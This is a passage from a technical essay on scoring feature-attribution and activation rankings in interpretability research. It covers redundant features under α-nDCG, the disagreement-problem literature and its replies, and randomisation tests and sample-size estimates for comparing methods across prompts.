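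### Duplicate features

Search engine evaluators use diversity metrics to avoid rewarding a list for near-identical pages, and the same metrics can handle redundant features. One of them, α-nDCG, multiplies an item's gain on a topic by 1 − α for each earlier item on the same topic. Repeated items get full credit at α = 0 and none at α = 1.

If the redundant features D and E count as one topic, their gain is 3.00, the effect of removing both. With α = 1, nDCG at 3 is 0.67 for activation and 0.73 for attribution, so attribution now scores higher. The order of the two methods on nDCG therefore depends on how one redundant pair is counted in the judgments.

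Two features can have similar descriptions without being duplicates. Suppose a dictionary has split a basketball feature in two, and each half independently adds 1 to the output score. Both are causes, so someone trying to find every cause should count both, while someone reading only five features may prefer to count the pair once.

### Earlier uses in explanation research

Researchers have used ranking metrics on explanations, but mostly to score rankings of a model's inputs, such as words or table columns, rather than its learned features. *Joint learning of interpretation and distillation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) trained a neural network to imitate a model made of decision trees, then compared explanations of the network's predictions with an importance ranking from the trees. Across five datasets, nDCG at 5 ranged from 0.75 to 0.95. Top-5 coverage, the share of the trees' five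 most important inputs that also appeared in the explanations' top five, ranged from 0.54 to 0.81.

They take the higher nDCG values as a sign that the top inputs were ranked fairly consistently. That is hard to judge without a random baseline, because nDCG and coverage have different scales. The reference also came from applying another explanation method to a different model, so the scores measure how closely one explanation matches another, not whether either identifies causes.

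Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they count as a disagreement between two explanations. Of these, 21 said they had often encountered one. Nearly all said that scores from different methods weren't directly comparable, so they looked at the leading inputs, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned the answers into six measures, shown here for the example's activation and attribution rankings:

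| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k in both lists | 0.33 |
| Rank agreement | Share in both lists at the same rank | 0.00 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and sign | 0.00 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over chosen items | −0.31 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 0.40 |

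The top-k rows use k = 3, and the other rows use all six features.

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares six explanation methods on two tabular datasets, a set of news articles and a set of images. For a news classifier, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 over the top 11 words. On images divided into regions, LIME and KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, had a feature agreement of 0.95. For individual pixels, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image was 0.001.

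These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. One table had only seven columns, and the top-k comparison used the top five, so any two lists must share at least three items, and random lists share 71% on average. Rank agreement scores, by contrast, tend to be low, because an item that moves by even one place gets no credit. Two random orders of about 44 words, the average length of the articles, would score only 0.02, so a score just below 0.1 is low but better than chance.

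In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolved disagreements between explanations in their work. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear answer, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

### Replies to the disagreement studies

Some researchers respond that the metric is at fault. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, imagine two methods explaining why a classifier labels "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" positive. Both give "great" by far the highest score but rank the six unimportant words in opposite orders. Kendall's tau between the two sets of scores is −0.43, while the Pearson correlation, which uses the scores instead of their ranks, is 0.99. Jukić and colleagues therefore recommend Pearson.

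The example is a good argument against using tau on a full list, but Pearson also has weaknesses, since a single word determines nearly the whole Pearson result here. Jukić and colleagues also point to higher Pearson values on real data, such as 0.58 where tau was 0.36, but the two coefficients have different scales. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.58 corresponds to a tau of about 0.39.

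In the invented example, which method has the higher Pearson correlation depends on whether the values are signed. Activation does better with absolute ablation effects (−0.08, against −0.27 for attribution), but attribution does better with signed values (0.26, against 0.13 for activation). *Ties Matter* (2023), which is about evaluating machine translation, advises reporting both Pearson and Kendall when both the sizes and the order matter. This seems right for features too, along with a metric for the top of the list.

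Another reply is to choose k separately for each sentence and method. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) point out in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* that agreement generally rises as k approaches the length of the sentence. They set k to the number of words whose scores are above the average and higher than those of both neighbours. For gradient times input, this raised agreement by 0.10 compared with a fixed k of 1, but by only 0.02 compared with a fixed k of 4, the average number of words that people had highlighted, so much of the benefit came from avoiding a poor fixed k.

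Their rule doesn't apply to dictionaries, because features have no natural neighbours. A threshold on the measured effects can set k for each prompt instead. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) notes that earlier ways of choosing k for each input don't explicitly handle negative scores, which would be a serious omission for features like F.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, question whether disagreement between methods is a fault. Methods make different assumptions about what it means for an input to be absent, so which explanation seems correct often depends on which assumptions someone prefers. In Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data, for example, gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the plain gradient disagreed strongly with both. The plain gradient measures sensitivity,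 while the other two estimate contributions, so there is little reason to expect the same ranking.

The objection is weaker once a researcher has fixed the output score, the replacement value and the tokens. If two methods estimate the effect of the same ablation and give different answers, at least one is wrong, and running the ablation shows which is closer. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that different explanation methods agree about them. That may be useful when building a new model, but it doesn't help explain an existing model's output.

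### Testing across prompts

One method can beat another on a single prompt by luck, so a general comparison needs many prompts. The amount of evidence depends on the number of prompts, not the number of features. A thousand features judged on one prompt aren't a thousand independent tests, because they share the same text, output score and model run.

Each method should rank the features on the same prompts, so that the researcher can compare the scores in pairs. A randomisation test then works as follows:

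1. subtract one method's score from the other's on each prompt, and average the differences;
2. flip the sign of each difference at random, and average again;
3. repeat step 2 about 10,000 times;
4. count how often the shuffled average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

If this happens in fewer than 5% of the repetitions, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Pairing helps because some prompts are hard for every method, and subtracting the scores removes much of that shared variation.

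For an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference δ at the 5% level, the number of prompts needed is roughly

n = 7.85 (s/δ)²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose each method's nDCG has a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts, and the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.7. Then s is 0.19, and the numbers needed are:

| True difference in nDCG | Prompts, if both methods use the same ones | Prompts for each method, if they use different ones |
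|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 30 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 118 | 393 |
| 0.02 | 736 | 2,453 |

TREC's early main task used 50 topics a year. On these assumptions, a test with 50 prompts would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.08. That may be sensitive enough to distinguish ranking by activation from ranking by attribution, but not to distinguish two similar gradient methods. A pilot with 20 or 30 prompts would give a realistic value of s. Pooled judgments for 118 short prompts would take about 33,000 forward passes, at the earlier estimate of 276 per prompt.

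Similar prompts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. A hundred indirect object prompts that differ only in the names are closer to one test repeated with small changes. Shu and colleagues' questions were also grouped, with about five per passage. With grouped prompts, the researcher should average the differences within each template or passage and treat those averages as the sample. The result applies only to the kinds of task sampled, so a hundred prompts from one template can't show how a method performs on long transcripts.

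Comparing many methods also increases the risk of a false positive. Five methods make ten pairs, and if the tests were independent, testing each pair at the 5% level would give a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Lowering the threshold for each pair to 0.5% keeps the overall risk at or below 5%.

A significant average difference still doesn't show which method to trust on the next prompt. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) ranks the explanation methods separately on each image, then measures how well the rankings agree. A value of 1 means the ranking is the same on every image, and a value near 0 means the rankings are random. The same calculation works with prompts in place of images. If attribution scores 0.05 higher than another method on average but wins on only 55% of prompts, someone explaining a single output has little reason to rely on attribution alone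 and would do better to ablate the top features from both lists.
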